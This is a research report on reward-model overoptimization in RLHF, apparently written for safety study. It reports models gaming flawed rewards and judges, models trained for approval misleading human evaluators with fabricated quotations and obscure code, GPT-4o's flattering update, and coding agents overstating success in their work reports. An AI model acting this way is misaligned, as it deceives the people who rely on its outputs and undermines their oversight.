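The final reward models had learned a good deal about content. When labelers made minimal edits to improve summaries, other labelers preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher 82.8% of the time. When researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, that model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time.

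The reward model did worse when the better summary was the shorter one. When an edit improved a summary and made it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, and the reward model only 62.6%. An appendix gives these figures as 76.2% and 66.0%. It also shows that the bias runs only against shorter summaries, because the reward model and people preferred edits that lengthened a summary at almost the same rate (89.2% and 88.6%). The labelers also liked longer summaries, within the 48-token limit, so the reward model seems to have exaggerated a real preference.

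A larger reward model fixed some of these quirks and worsened others. The 6.7-billion-parameter version usually rejected the pointless "What should I do?", but it preferred a post's title to the same title printed twice only 58% of the time, compared with 85% for the smaller model.

Older automatic measures stopped tracking labelers' preferences sooner. ROUGE, long a standard measure in summarization research, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference summary. It agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised models, but only 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance, on pairs from the summarizer trained on approval. The larger reward model's agreement also dropped, from about 70% to 62%, but labelers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time on the latter pairs, so their choices were hard for any model to predict.

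Stiennon and colleagues also optimized each measure directly with best-of-n sampling, in which the supervised model writes $n$ summaries of a post and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. They tried values of $n$ up to 2,048 and found that summary quality peaked earlier, and at a much lower level, when they selected by ROUGE than when they selected by their reward models.

Best-of-n involves no training, but it still shifts the distribution of outputs, by an amount that we can calculate. Rank everything the supervised model might write about a post by score, and let $u$, between 0 and 1, be a summary's position in that ranking. A single draw has density 1 at every $u$, and the best of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$. If no two summaries tie, the KL divergence is

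$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\big(nu^{n-1}\big)\,du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Choosing the best of 512 summaries gives a KL divergence of 5.2 from the original model. Reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence for the same benefit. When the two methods reached the same average reward, labelers rated their summaries about the same. A KL divergence of 10 therefore corresponds to a different average reward under each method.

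### The shape of the curve

Collecting enough human judgements to trace such curves precisely is too expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, three OpenAI researchers therefore replaced the reviewer with a model. This "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, marked the response it scored higher in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy and scored its output with the gold model. The prompts were general instructions rather than texts to summarize, but the training process was otherwise the same.

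Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence, and shift the scores so that the starting model averages 0. The gold scores then fit two simple formulas, one for each method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \gamma d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \gamma\log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. (The paper's symbol for $\gamma$ is $\beta$, which this report already uses for the weight of the KL penalty.) Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast quality rises at first, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly further optimization lowers it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it still fit when they tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

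Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. The slope is $\alpha - 2\gamma d$ for best-of-n and $\alpha - \gamma\log d - \gamma$ for reinforcement learning.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/2\gamma$ | $e^{\alpha/\gamma - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\gamma$ | $\gamma e^{\alpha/\gamma - 1}$ |
| Distance $d$ at which the gain is gone | $\alpha/\gamma$ | $e^{\alpha/\gamma}$ |

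Best-of-n reaches its maximum score at $d = \alpha/2\gamma$, although one caption in the paper gives this value as the maximum score itself. Since KL divergence is $d^2$, best-of-n loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.2$, best-of-n would peak at a KL divergence of 6.25, which takes about 1,400 samples per prompt. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion samples per prompt, so the number of samples needed limits how far best-of-n can go in practice, while reinforcement learning has no such limit.

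The proxy's own score keeps climbing throughout, roughly in proportion to $d$. Simple noise can explain why the gold score climbs more slowly. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed. Choosing outputs by proxy score then delivers only a fraction of the apparent gain,

$$\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}$$

which is one half if the two variances are equal. But half of a growing gain still grows, so noise of this kind can't make quality fall. The researchers put the fall down mainly to outputs outside the range the proxy was trained on, where a feature such as length no longer goes with quality. The pleas for help in the Reddit summaries look like a case of this.

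At a given KL divergence, the commonly used KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not improve the gold score. It affected the gold score only by making training settle earlier, much as if the researchers had stopped the run by hand. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. The result is consistent with the Reddit experiment, in which summarizers with a heavier penalty avoided the collapse, because those summarizers also ended closer to their starting point.

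### Two gaps

Both experiments compare a reward model with the reviewer it is supposed to predict. Developers also need to know how the reviewer's approval compares with the source. Write $V(x,y)$ for the true value of summary $y$ of source $x$, as before, and $a(x,y)$ for the reviewer's average approval. On a common scale, the reward model's total error splits into two parts:

$$r(x,y) - V(x,y) = \big[r(x,y) - a(x,y)\big] + \big[a(x,y) - V(x,y)\big]$$

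We call the first bracket the *reward-model gap* and the second the *reviewer gap*. When reviewers see only the summary, $a(x,y)$ equals $g(y)$ from the last section, which doesn't depend on the source.

The gold-model experiments have no gap between the reviewer's judgment and the truth, because they treat the gold score as the truth. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* calls this its main limitation. The paper notes that mistaken labels are another source of overoptimization, as when labelers choose an option that only appears to match what they want. Its example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it were grasping a ball.

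The reviewer gap was small in the Reddit experiment because the labelers had the posts. They could rate a summary lower for inventing a compromise offer as well as for being badly written.

If the team had shown summaries from the same series of summarizers to reviewers who saw only the summaries, and had trained the reward model on such reviewers' judgements, approval would still have risen and then fallen. These reviewers would also have objected at a KL divergence of 250, since they could tell that "thoghtwise" is wrong without reading the post. But the peak would mark only the point at which the reward model stops predicting approval. Faithfulness could have been falling since the first step, in which case a developer who stopped at the peak would have kept all of the damage. In the worked example, approval rose from 0.916 to 0.959 while true value fell to 0.70.

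Stopping at a small KL divergence doesn't help much either, because a summarizer can learn to hide a fact without moving far from where it started. In the worked example, 30% of the sources contain an error, and the summarizer initially writes an all-clear for 10% of those. Raising that probability from 0.1 to 1 produces a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.3, on the sources with an error. Nothing has to change on the other 70%, so the average over all sources is 0.7. By comparison, the main Reddit summarizer ended at 18. The OpenAI researchers make the same point more generally, writing that small, well-targeted changes could alter a model's behaviour substantially while keeping the KL divergence small.

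A more accurate reward model could even make things worse. In the reinforcement learning formula with $\alpha$ at 1, lowering $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 7.4 to 20, so a developer who trains to the peak trains much further. In the bridge inspection example, where reviewers can't see the source, the trained summarizer still mentioned the crack 55% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.05. If the developer lowered $\beta$ to 0.02 because the reward model was better, the all-clear's 0.1 lead in reward would multiply its odds by $e^5$, about 148, and the summarizer would mention the crack about 6% of the time.

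All of this is inferred from the derivations, since neither experiment measured a reviewer gap. A direct test would have two groups judge the same series of summarizers, one with the posts and one without, and look for the KL divergence at which their verdicts start to differ. Wen and colleagues came closer to such a test in question answering, where they compared people's approval with the correct answers.

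OpenAI released a model with a related problem. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* recounts that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o so flattering that it praised a user for claiming to be God. The reward for that update included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Offline benchmarks looked good, and users in A/B tests preferred the new version. Expert testers said that it "felt off", but OpenAI had no evaluation that tracked flattery. Users approved of the worse model because they enjoyed the flattery, not because a source was hidden from them.

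### More labels, larger reward models and ensembles

Most remedies for overoptimization make the reward model better at predicting its reviewers' judgments. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. In the gold-model experiments, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training a proxy on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, but training it on four times as many comparisons improved the score considerably. Larger proxies had a lower $\gamma$. Increasing the size of the optimized language model from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the amount of overoptimization.

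Developers can also collect fresh labels during training and refit the reward model, as the Reddit team did. If training covers a distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, each with a new reward model, and the coefficients stay the same, each round contributes $(d/k)\big(\alpha - \gamma\log(d/k)\big)$. The total is

$$d(\alpha - \gamma\log d + \gamma\log k)$$

so refitting adds $\gamma d\log k$ to the final gold score. The researchers derived this result but didn't test it, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

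Another remedy is to train several reward models and trust them only where they agree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five proxies on the same labels from a gold model, with different random seeds, and combined their scores in three ways. One was the plain average. Another was the lowest of the five scores, which protects the summarizer's developer as long as at least one proxy isn't fooled. The last subtracted a penalty for disagreement:

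$$R(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i R_i(x,y) - \lambda\,\text{Var}_i\big[R_i(x,y)\big]$$

where $k$ is the number of proxies and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. To imitate disagreement between human labelers, they also ran versions in which a random 25% of the labels were wrong.

With best-of-n, the lowest-score rule and the disagreement penalty showed no overoptimization up to 12,500 samples per prompt, even with noisy labels. The plain average overoptimized when labels were noisy, because one reward model that scores a bad output far too high can raise the average. With reinforcement learning, the lowest-score rule and the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to remove it. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which clearly lowered quality.

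These are good results, but success was again measured by the gold model's score. Suppose all five proxies learn perfectly from summary-only reviewers. By the derivation in the last section, proxy $i$ gives a summary the score $g(y) + c_i(x)$. The average and the lowest of the five scores each equal $g(y)$ plus a constant that depends only on the source, and the variance of the five is the same for every summary of that source. All three rules therefore rank the summaries exactly as $g(y)$ does, and the proxies agree as closely on a false all-clear as on a true one.

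Imperfect proxies might do better if some of them kept a sensitivity to faithfulness from their earlier training as language models and others lost it. They would then give the false all-clear different scores, and the cautious rules would lower its overall score. A developer couldn't count on that, though, and more labels would tend to remove the differences. The random wrong labels don't reproduce the problem, because random mistakes shrink the difference between two summaries' scores without reversing it, whereas reviewers who can't see page 140 all make the same mistake.

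### Which flaws training finds

Developers often use a language model as the reviewer and use its verdict directly as the reward. This avoids the errors a separate reward model would make in predicting the reviewer's verdicts, but leaves the reviewer's own mistakes. In *Which Loopholes Get Found*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) asked whether developers can predict which of those mistakes training will exploit.

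Lyu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The judge was given the reference answer. A rule-based checker recorded which answers were correct, but its verdicts did not affect the reward. Earlier work had found that such judges sometimes accept absurd answers, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues studied 14 such patterns. For each, they measured how often the model produced it before training and the judge's *false approval rate*, the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer judges to be right (papers call it the false positive rate). Multiplying these two rates by the number of answers per training step gives the pattern's *exposure*, the expected number of undeserved rewards per step. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of them and that the judge wrongly approves half the time has an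 exposure of about 5.

The untrained model almost never produced these patterns (19 times in 174,760 answers), so the researchers planted them during an earlier round of fine-tuning, at rates they controlled. They counted a pattern as exploited once the share of answers that showed it and were wrong but accepted had risen by 5 percentage points. This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first in all 12. The pattern with the highest false approval rate was exploited first in only 6 of those runs. In six further runs, the researchers planted just two patterns, chosen so that predictions based on exposure and on a single factor would differ. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six.

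A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether training would exploit it. One judge, a fine-tuned version of another, scored higher than the original on ordinary answers (0.979 against 0.933) but accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, training exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one run.

Exposure predicts only which flaw appears first. In several runs another flaw later took over, and each time the judge accepted it more often than the first. The evidence also comes from only one small model, using planted patterns and mathematics answers. A human reader would immediately reject a lone brace.

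A false all-clear is a different kind of flaw because it can read exactly like a true one, and a judge who sees only the summary would then approve both equally often. Nobody would need to plant this flaw, either. In the worked example, 3% of the first summaries are false all-clears, or nearly 8 in a batch of 256. If the judge approved most of them, their exposure would be several times 1.92, the lowest at which any pattern took hold in the main runs. That threshold comes from mathematics answers and may not apply to summaries, but it suggests that ordinary oversights could be common enough for training to reinforce.

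GRPO, the training method that Lyu and colleagues used, could add to the pressure. It samples a group of answers to each prompt, eight in their runs, and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. In their runs, training exploited flaws only on hard problems, where the judge at first accepted about a fifth of the answers, so each accepted answer stood out. If seven of eight summaries of the cracked bridge's inspection include a warning and one gives the all-clear, and nothing else affects their approval, the all-clear gets an advantage of about 2.5 whether it outscores the warnings by 0.16 or by 0.01. This is because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the difference.

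## What reviewers approve: studies with people

Training on summary-only approval can push a summarizer away from its source, and how far depends on what people like in a text they can't check. The bridge example assumed that reviewers score an all-clear a little higher than a warning. Experiments with people give some idea of what they actually prefer, and of what happens when training exploits those preferences.

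### Scores with and without the article

Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, had people judge the same summaries with and without the source article. They took 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, each summarized by 12 systems, and hired Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test. Under the *Prior* protocol, workers saw only the summary. They had to imagine that it summarized a longer news story and rate how good a summary they thought it was from 1 to 5. Under the *Ref-free* protocol, workers also got the article, and rated how well the summary captured the article's key points and left out everything else. Each summary received three scores under each protocol.

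When the researchers averaged the scores for each system, the two sets of averages correlated at 0.926. A developer would have ranked these 12 systems almost identically whether or not the judges had the article.

This could be good news if summaries that look good usually are good, but it could also mean that workers who had the article still judged mostly by appearance. Several of the other results suggest the second explanation. Systems that wrote longer summaries scored higher under both protocols, with correlations of 0.833 without the article and 0.875 with it. The Reddit reward models also gave longer summaries higher scores. Controlling for length using the published correlations lowers the 0.926 correlation between the protocols to about 0.74, which is still high but is based on only 12 systems.

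Liu and colleagues also had a more objective measure. They split each article's reference summary, the one published with it, into single facts, and workers ticked the facts that a system's summary contained. Workers agreed well on this narrow task, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is full agreement). But the fact counts, adjusted for length, had almost no correlation with the workers' ratings, either without the article (0.048) or with it (−0.093). If reading the article had helped workers see which summaries contained the important facts, the second correlation should have been clearly higher. However, the reference summary is only one person's choice of what mattered, which may explain part of the mismatch.

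Workers agreed poorly on the ratings themselves, with an alpha of 0.35 without the article and only 0.22 with it. Liu and colleagues looked more closely at four workers who had each scored about 20 articles. A worker's scores with the article correlated at 0.404 with the same worker's scores without it, but at only 0.188 with other workers' scores with the article, so personal taste predicted a worker's scores better than the scores of others who had read the same text.

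The correlation between the two protocols was 0.526 for individual summaries of the same article, which is the comparison that matters in training. Noise alone could explain why this is lower than 0.926, without any effect from the article, because averaging over 100 articles removes much more noise than averaging over three workers per summary. By a rough calculation from the two alphas (with the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates how reliable an average of several raters is), the correlation would reach only about 0.53 even if both protocols measured exactly the same thing.

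Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained partly on outputs people rated highly. GPT-3's summaries scored highest under both protocols (3.72 and 3.76), and the reference summaries scored lowest (2.85 and 2.94). Length can't explain GPT-3's lead over BART, an older system, because both averaged 69.5 words. Yet GPT-3's summaries contained only 27% of the facts in the reference summaries, the smallest share among the four systems tested; the highest share was 43%. The researchers warn that models trained on human feedback may be fitting preferences unrelated to the article.

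These results don't measure how well people catch false statements. The workers who had the article rated *salience*, whether a summary contains the important points and only those. Their instructions didn't mention accuracy, so a worker could have spotted an invented detail and still given a high score. The study does show that giving reviewers the source may change their judgements very little unless they also have a reason to use it.

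### Questions that need the source

*SEAHORSE* (2023), a Google dataset of 96,645 rated summaries in six languages, used full-time, trained annotators who answered up to six yes-or-no questions about each summary. They saw only the summary while judging whether it was comprehensible, free of repetition and grammatical. They then saw the article and judged whether it supported everything in the summary (attribution), whether the summary captured the main ideas, and whether it was concise.

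| Share of "yes" answers | Comprehensible | Free of repetition | Grammatical | Supported by the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written reference | 97% | 97% | 91% | 54% |
| PaLM, fine-tuned | 98% | 98% | 90% | 69% |
| PaLM, given one example | 88% | 85% | 79% | 71% |
| Small mT5, barely trained | 71% | 43% | 59% | 27% |

More than four in ten of the reference summaries were readable but did not get a "yes" on attribution. Many of these texts were never meant to stand in for the article, so the journalists weren't necessarily careless. But a reviewer who saw only the summary would have found little wrong with most of them.

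The three summary-only questions do identify very bad systems, such as the barely trained mT5 model, which did poorly on every question. They are much less useful for choosing between good ones. PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter Google model, prompted with one example, lost to its fine-tuned version on all three questions and narrowly beat it on attribution. Copying is the likely reason, since in 14% of cases the first fifth of the prompted model's summary exactly matched the beginning of the article. Copying kept the summaries faithful, as it had for the summarizers that Ziegler and colleagues trained, but here it didn't make them read better. Training on the three questions would have favoured the fine-tuned model and discouraged copying.

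*SEAHORSE* doesn't include a test in which raters guess at attribution before seeing the article, so it doesn't show how often people can tell that a summary is false from the summary alone.

### Confident wording

If reviewers can't or don't check a claim, whether they believe it may depend on its tone. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested this with news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers. First, one group of crowdworkers marked each of 900 outputs for ten types of error, while a separate group gave each output an overall score from 1 to 5. A regression estimated how far each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most. Factual errors, and misstatements of the information supplied with the request, lowered it much less.

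That could reflect people's values, but it could also mean that they missed the errors. To separate these explanations, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models sound authoritative and persuasive in some outputs and cautious and uncertain in others. Crowdworkers marked errors in these outputs as before. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each error type themselves.

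The crowdworkers underestimated both factual errors and misstatements of the source, missing more when the writing was assertive and fewer when it was cautious. They found more factual errors in the cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because the cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims. The crowdworkers would therefore have judged a summarizer less accurate for hedging, even though hedging reduced its factual errors.

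These crowdworkers had the source in front of them when they judged a summary. To assess a factual claim that went beyond the source, they had to rely on what they knew or look it up. In both cases they could check the evidence, but doing so took effort. Tone should therefore matter at least as much to reviewers who have no source, though this is an inference that Hosking and colleagues didn't test.

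Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores, though Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could run either way. People may like assertive text, or they may think that good text sounds assertive. The evidence about training is even weaker, and they call it preliminary. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose outputs scored equally well, but it also differed from those models in many other ways.

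### Training a model to win approval

Wen and colleagues went a step further. They trained models on a stand-in for human approval and then asked people to judge the results.

One of their tasks was the reading exercise described earlier, in which a model picks one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argues for it. The questions came from the QuALITY dataset, and the model started as Llama-2-7B, fine-tuned to imitate human answers and arguments. The researchers trained it with two rewards. The *task-specific* reward model was trained on people's evaluations of answers and arguments for such questions, and the *general* one on 38,716 preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two chatbots' replies.

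In the other task, the model (Deepseek-Coder-7B) wrote Python programs for problems from the APPS collection. Each problem comes with about 34 automatic tests, and a program counts as correct only if it passes them all. The researchers had found that people checking such programs wrote only 2.4 simple tests on average, so they simulated a human reviewer with a rule that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The rule's results correlated at 0.59 with real evaluators' judgments, close to the 0.63 correlation between evaluators.

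For the final judgements, Wen and colleagues recruited 35 evaluators on the freelancing site Upwork for the reading questions and 10 students for the programs. The researchers had screened out people who agreed blindly with the model or did careless work. Evaluators had three minutes per question, with the passage available, or ten minutes per program, in which they could write and run their own tests. They earned more money for correct judgements. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training on approval.

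| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Evaluators who became less accurate | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three. The false approval rates cover only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it answered correctly can't explain the rise. After training, people who could see the passage approved about two-thirds of the wrong answers. Approval and overestimation rose together, a combination Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation.

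An error rate of 58.5% on a two-way choice is worse than guessing, possibly in part because the scoring counted "not sure" as a rejection, so an unsure evaluator was wrong whenever the answer was right. The evaluators kept up their effort after training. They used the full three minutes on reading questions both before and after training, and on programs they spent slightly longer after training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

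### How the wrong answers got through

Before training, the reading model often argued for one answer and then switched to the other, or gave evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its fabricated evidence was more convincing. When asked about the effects of open-access publishing, it supported the wrong answer with what looked like quotations that included named researchers, dates and sums of money. An evaluator wrote, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

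It also quoted the text selectively. One question was whether the Belphins, characters in a science-fiction story, were robots or aliens. The correct answer was robots. Both versions of the model chose aliens and quoted passages in support, but only the trained model's quotations convinced the evaluator. An evaluator who has time to look up a quotation can tell whether it was invented, but has to read the rest of the text to notice what the model left out.

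Evaluators accepted the trained model's wrong programs for a different reason. The programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators gave up following the code and relied on their own tests, which the wrong programs then passed. In one case, the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8%. But the earlier model's program failed the first test its evaluator wrote, while the trained model's passed every test its evaluator tried. The trained model had never seen these tests in training, but it had been rewarded for programs that pass simple tests, which is the kind the evaluators wrote.

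Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward, and had people judge the outputs for 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or fell, and false approval increased much less than before. They conclude that the flawed reward taught the models to exploit human weaknesses. This is convincing for programs, because evaluators also became better calibrated. The reading version is harder to interpret because its reward depended only on the chosen answer, so nothing encouraged the model to argue well, whether its answer was right or wrong. The evaluators found its explanations unconvincing and often chose "not sure".

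The researchers tested whether a developer could detect this kind of misleading output from a model's internal activations, using a small classifier called a *probe*. Similar probes had scored 99.3%, where chance is 50%, at picking out wrong programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. On the models trained for approval, the probe did little better than chance.

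### A failed replication

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models, unlike the evaluators, didn't have the passage. During training, both reading reward models received only the question, the possible answers and the model's argument. They could therefore reward an answer for sounding like answers that people had approved, but not for being correct.

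The answering model had a similar problem. The code cut the stories to fit a limit of 482 tokens, although the average story has about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it rated the shortened one as insufficient to settle the question in 88.6% of the training examples. When they reran the original setup with the general reward, the model ended up choosing the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question, and defending it. The model supplied with the original code already chose B 88.5% of the time before reinforcement learning began.

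Next they repaired the setup by giving the full story to both the answering model and the reward model, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and having the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original run it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model and prompts but removed the full story, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the fall in the original run must have depended partly on the older model or its prompts.

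Wen's team defended the design in a reply that Chandna and colleagues published with their critique on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that people short of time can't check long articles, and that they left the passage out of the reward to simulate this. They added that many developers cut off long inputs for lack of computing power. The critics answer that the paper described a standard training process and never mentioned these choices. They have a point, since an answering model that can't see the evidence has little to learn except persuasion. The critics accept that optimizing for approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, but they doubt that this experiment shows how large the effect is in ordinary training.

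The critique makes the reading experiment more relevant to summary-only reviewers in one respect and less in another. The reward came from a judge without the source, as in the derivation of $g(y) + c(x)$, so Wen and colleagues gave people limited time to check a model whose answers hadn't been checked against the story at all during training. But a summarizer normally has the source, and this model mostly didn't. It was often bluffing about a story it hadn't read, while the summarizer in the bridge example can read page 140 and leave it out. Neither team trained a model that had the full story against a reward model that had none of it. Chandna and colleagues restored the story to both at once, so we can't tell from the jump to 72% how much of the improvement came from a better-informed reward. They also reran only the general-reward version and didn't repeat the human evaluations.

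The programming result holds up better. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short in training, and that a 384-token output limit may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But they would be somewhat surprised if these problems explained most of the effect. The simulated reviewer here lacked the other 32 or so tests, and the model could usually read its whole assignment. The main weakness is the small sample. With only ten evaluators, the rise in error rates was just significant ($p = 0.049$).

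### Feedback from users

Users give feedback in passing, whereas labelers are employed to judge carefully. Chandna and colleagues say that training on user feedback has already misled people in real products. The users who preferred GPT-4o's flattering update each saw only their own conversation. Someone who read that their business plan was brilliant couldn't see that nearly everyone's plan got praise, which would have made the compliment mean much less. Users' clicks were only part of the reward for that update, so this case doesn't show how much of the flattery came from them.

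*Machine Bullshit* (2025) looks for a broader effect, defined as indifference to truth. It uses a simulated marketplace, political questions and a general benchmark to test two Llama models that an earlier project had trained with RLHF. It divides the behaviour into four types and examines which type contributes most to users' poor decisions. The paper argues that training on the preferences people express systematically produces this indifference. This is easy to understand in a marketplace, where a buyer who approves of an assistant's advice on the spot can't yet see whether the product has the promised features. But both models have at most 8 billion parameters and come from the same project, so the results are not strong evidence about RLHF in general.

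### Persuasion, hidden errors and reassurance

The evidence is strongest for persuasion. Hosking and colleagues found that confident wording makes errors harder for people to notice even before training on approval, and Wen and colleagues found that this training made wrong answers more convincing to people. The two studies used different models and tasks, and they don't share the same weaknesses. It is still unknown how strong the effect would be in a summarizer that can read its source.

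The programs are the best evidence about hidden errors, because evaluators missed the mistakes even after running checks of their own choosing. *SEAHORSE* also found many unsupported claims in summaries, which reviewers who see only the summary could miss. But a bug in a program is different from a crack left out of a summary, and none of these studies measured whether training on approval makes a summarizer leave out facts. People's preference for long summaries might even reduce omissions by rewarding coverage, though the summarizer could instead fill the space with something more pleasant.

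The evidence is weakest for the claim that reviewers prefer reassurance. The GPT-4o users liked praise for themselves, but that doesn't show that reviewers would prefer good news about a bridge. People's low opinion of cautious writing doesn't settle the question either, because a warning can be assertive, as in "The joint on the north span is cracked and needs repair." Reviewers might score that higher than an all-clear because it is more specific and more useful, and training on their scores would then favor warnings over reassurance. Researchers could test this easily by writing pairs of summaries that match in length and tone, one with bad news and one with good news, and asking people to score them without the source.

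## Reports that coding agents write about their own work

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by reading and editing files and running commands, then tells its user what it did. This closing message, the *work report*, summarizes the log of the agent's actions, and users often read little else. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) cites interviews in which developers described overseeing agents through summaries and spot checks. A user who approves work on that basis is close to a summary-only reviewer, although they could also open the log or run the software.

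The summarizer in the bridge example described someone else's inspection and couldn't alter page 140. A coding agent reports on its own work, so a warning is often an admission that it failed. The agent also decides much of what its log contains. The agent in the installation example hid an error by discarding the message, but an agent can also keep a failure out of its log without discarding anything, by never running the test that would reveal it.

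### Claims that users challenged

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, looked for false claims in SWE-chat, a public collection of coding-agent sessions that developers chose to share. They began with 1,221 passages that another team had marked as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept a case only if the user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had then admitted the claim was wrong or corrected it. That left 395 claims. They excluded 56 because the records couldn't establish the state of the work, and classified the other 339, which came from 258 cases. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the evidence contradicted it or it went further than the records could support.

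| Category | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | "Done", when the agent had pushed the work to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | 14 pending tasks, when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | An unproven cause of silent audio, stated as fact |
| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | A fix "already on" a pull request that had merged before the fix existed |

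(Some claims belong to more than one category, so the counts add up to more than 339.)

In one session, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and wrote, "This ensures tables exist before the checkpoint and shadow indexers try to query them." The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent looked at its routine again and found that it processed its SQL (the language of database commands) in chunks and discarded any chunk that began with a comment. Every chunk began with a comment, so the routine created no tables.

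The agent did make the edit, and nothing in the report would have made a reader doubt the claim about its effect. A list of the agent's actions wouldn't have helped much, since it would have shown the agent adding the calls. To catch the error, someone had to read the routine closely or start the server.

In many of the overstated successes, the agent does some real work and then claims a result it hasn't established. One agent tested a rebuilt plugin against a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start without hanging. It hung on the user's next attempt. The agent that wrote "Done" had passed 225 tests before it pushed its work to the wrong place. Rewarding agents for passing tests would therefore have reinforced the work in both cases without correcting either report.

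Resolving such a claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, with medians of 3 turns and 5.6 minutes.

All these cases depend on a user noticing something. Users tend to discover a false "Done" when they try the feature, but they may never question a wrong explanation of an error. The 69.3% could therefore overstate the share of all unfaithful reporting that concerns success.

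### Reports drawn at random

To find out how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues separately drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. They removed messages that weren't work reports and a few doubtful ones, which left 435 reports. One author compared the claims in each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another author verified the result. They didn't count a claim as unfaithful just because the agent hadn't run a test.

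The researchers found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%), and two or more in 100 of them. The true share in this sample could be higher, because they left claims unresolved when the evidence was missing. The sample comes from developers who volunteered to share public projects, and the researchers don't offer it as an estimate for coding agents in general. A long report also has more chances to contain a false claim than a short one. The detection results below imply that about 480 of the 2,356 claims the researchers could settle were unfaithful, or roughly one in five.

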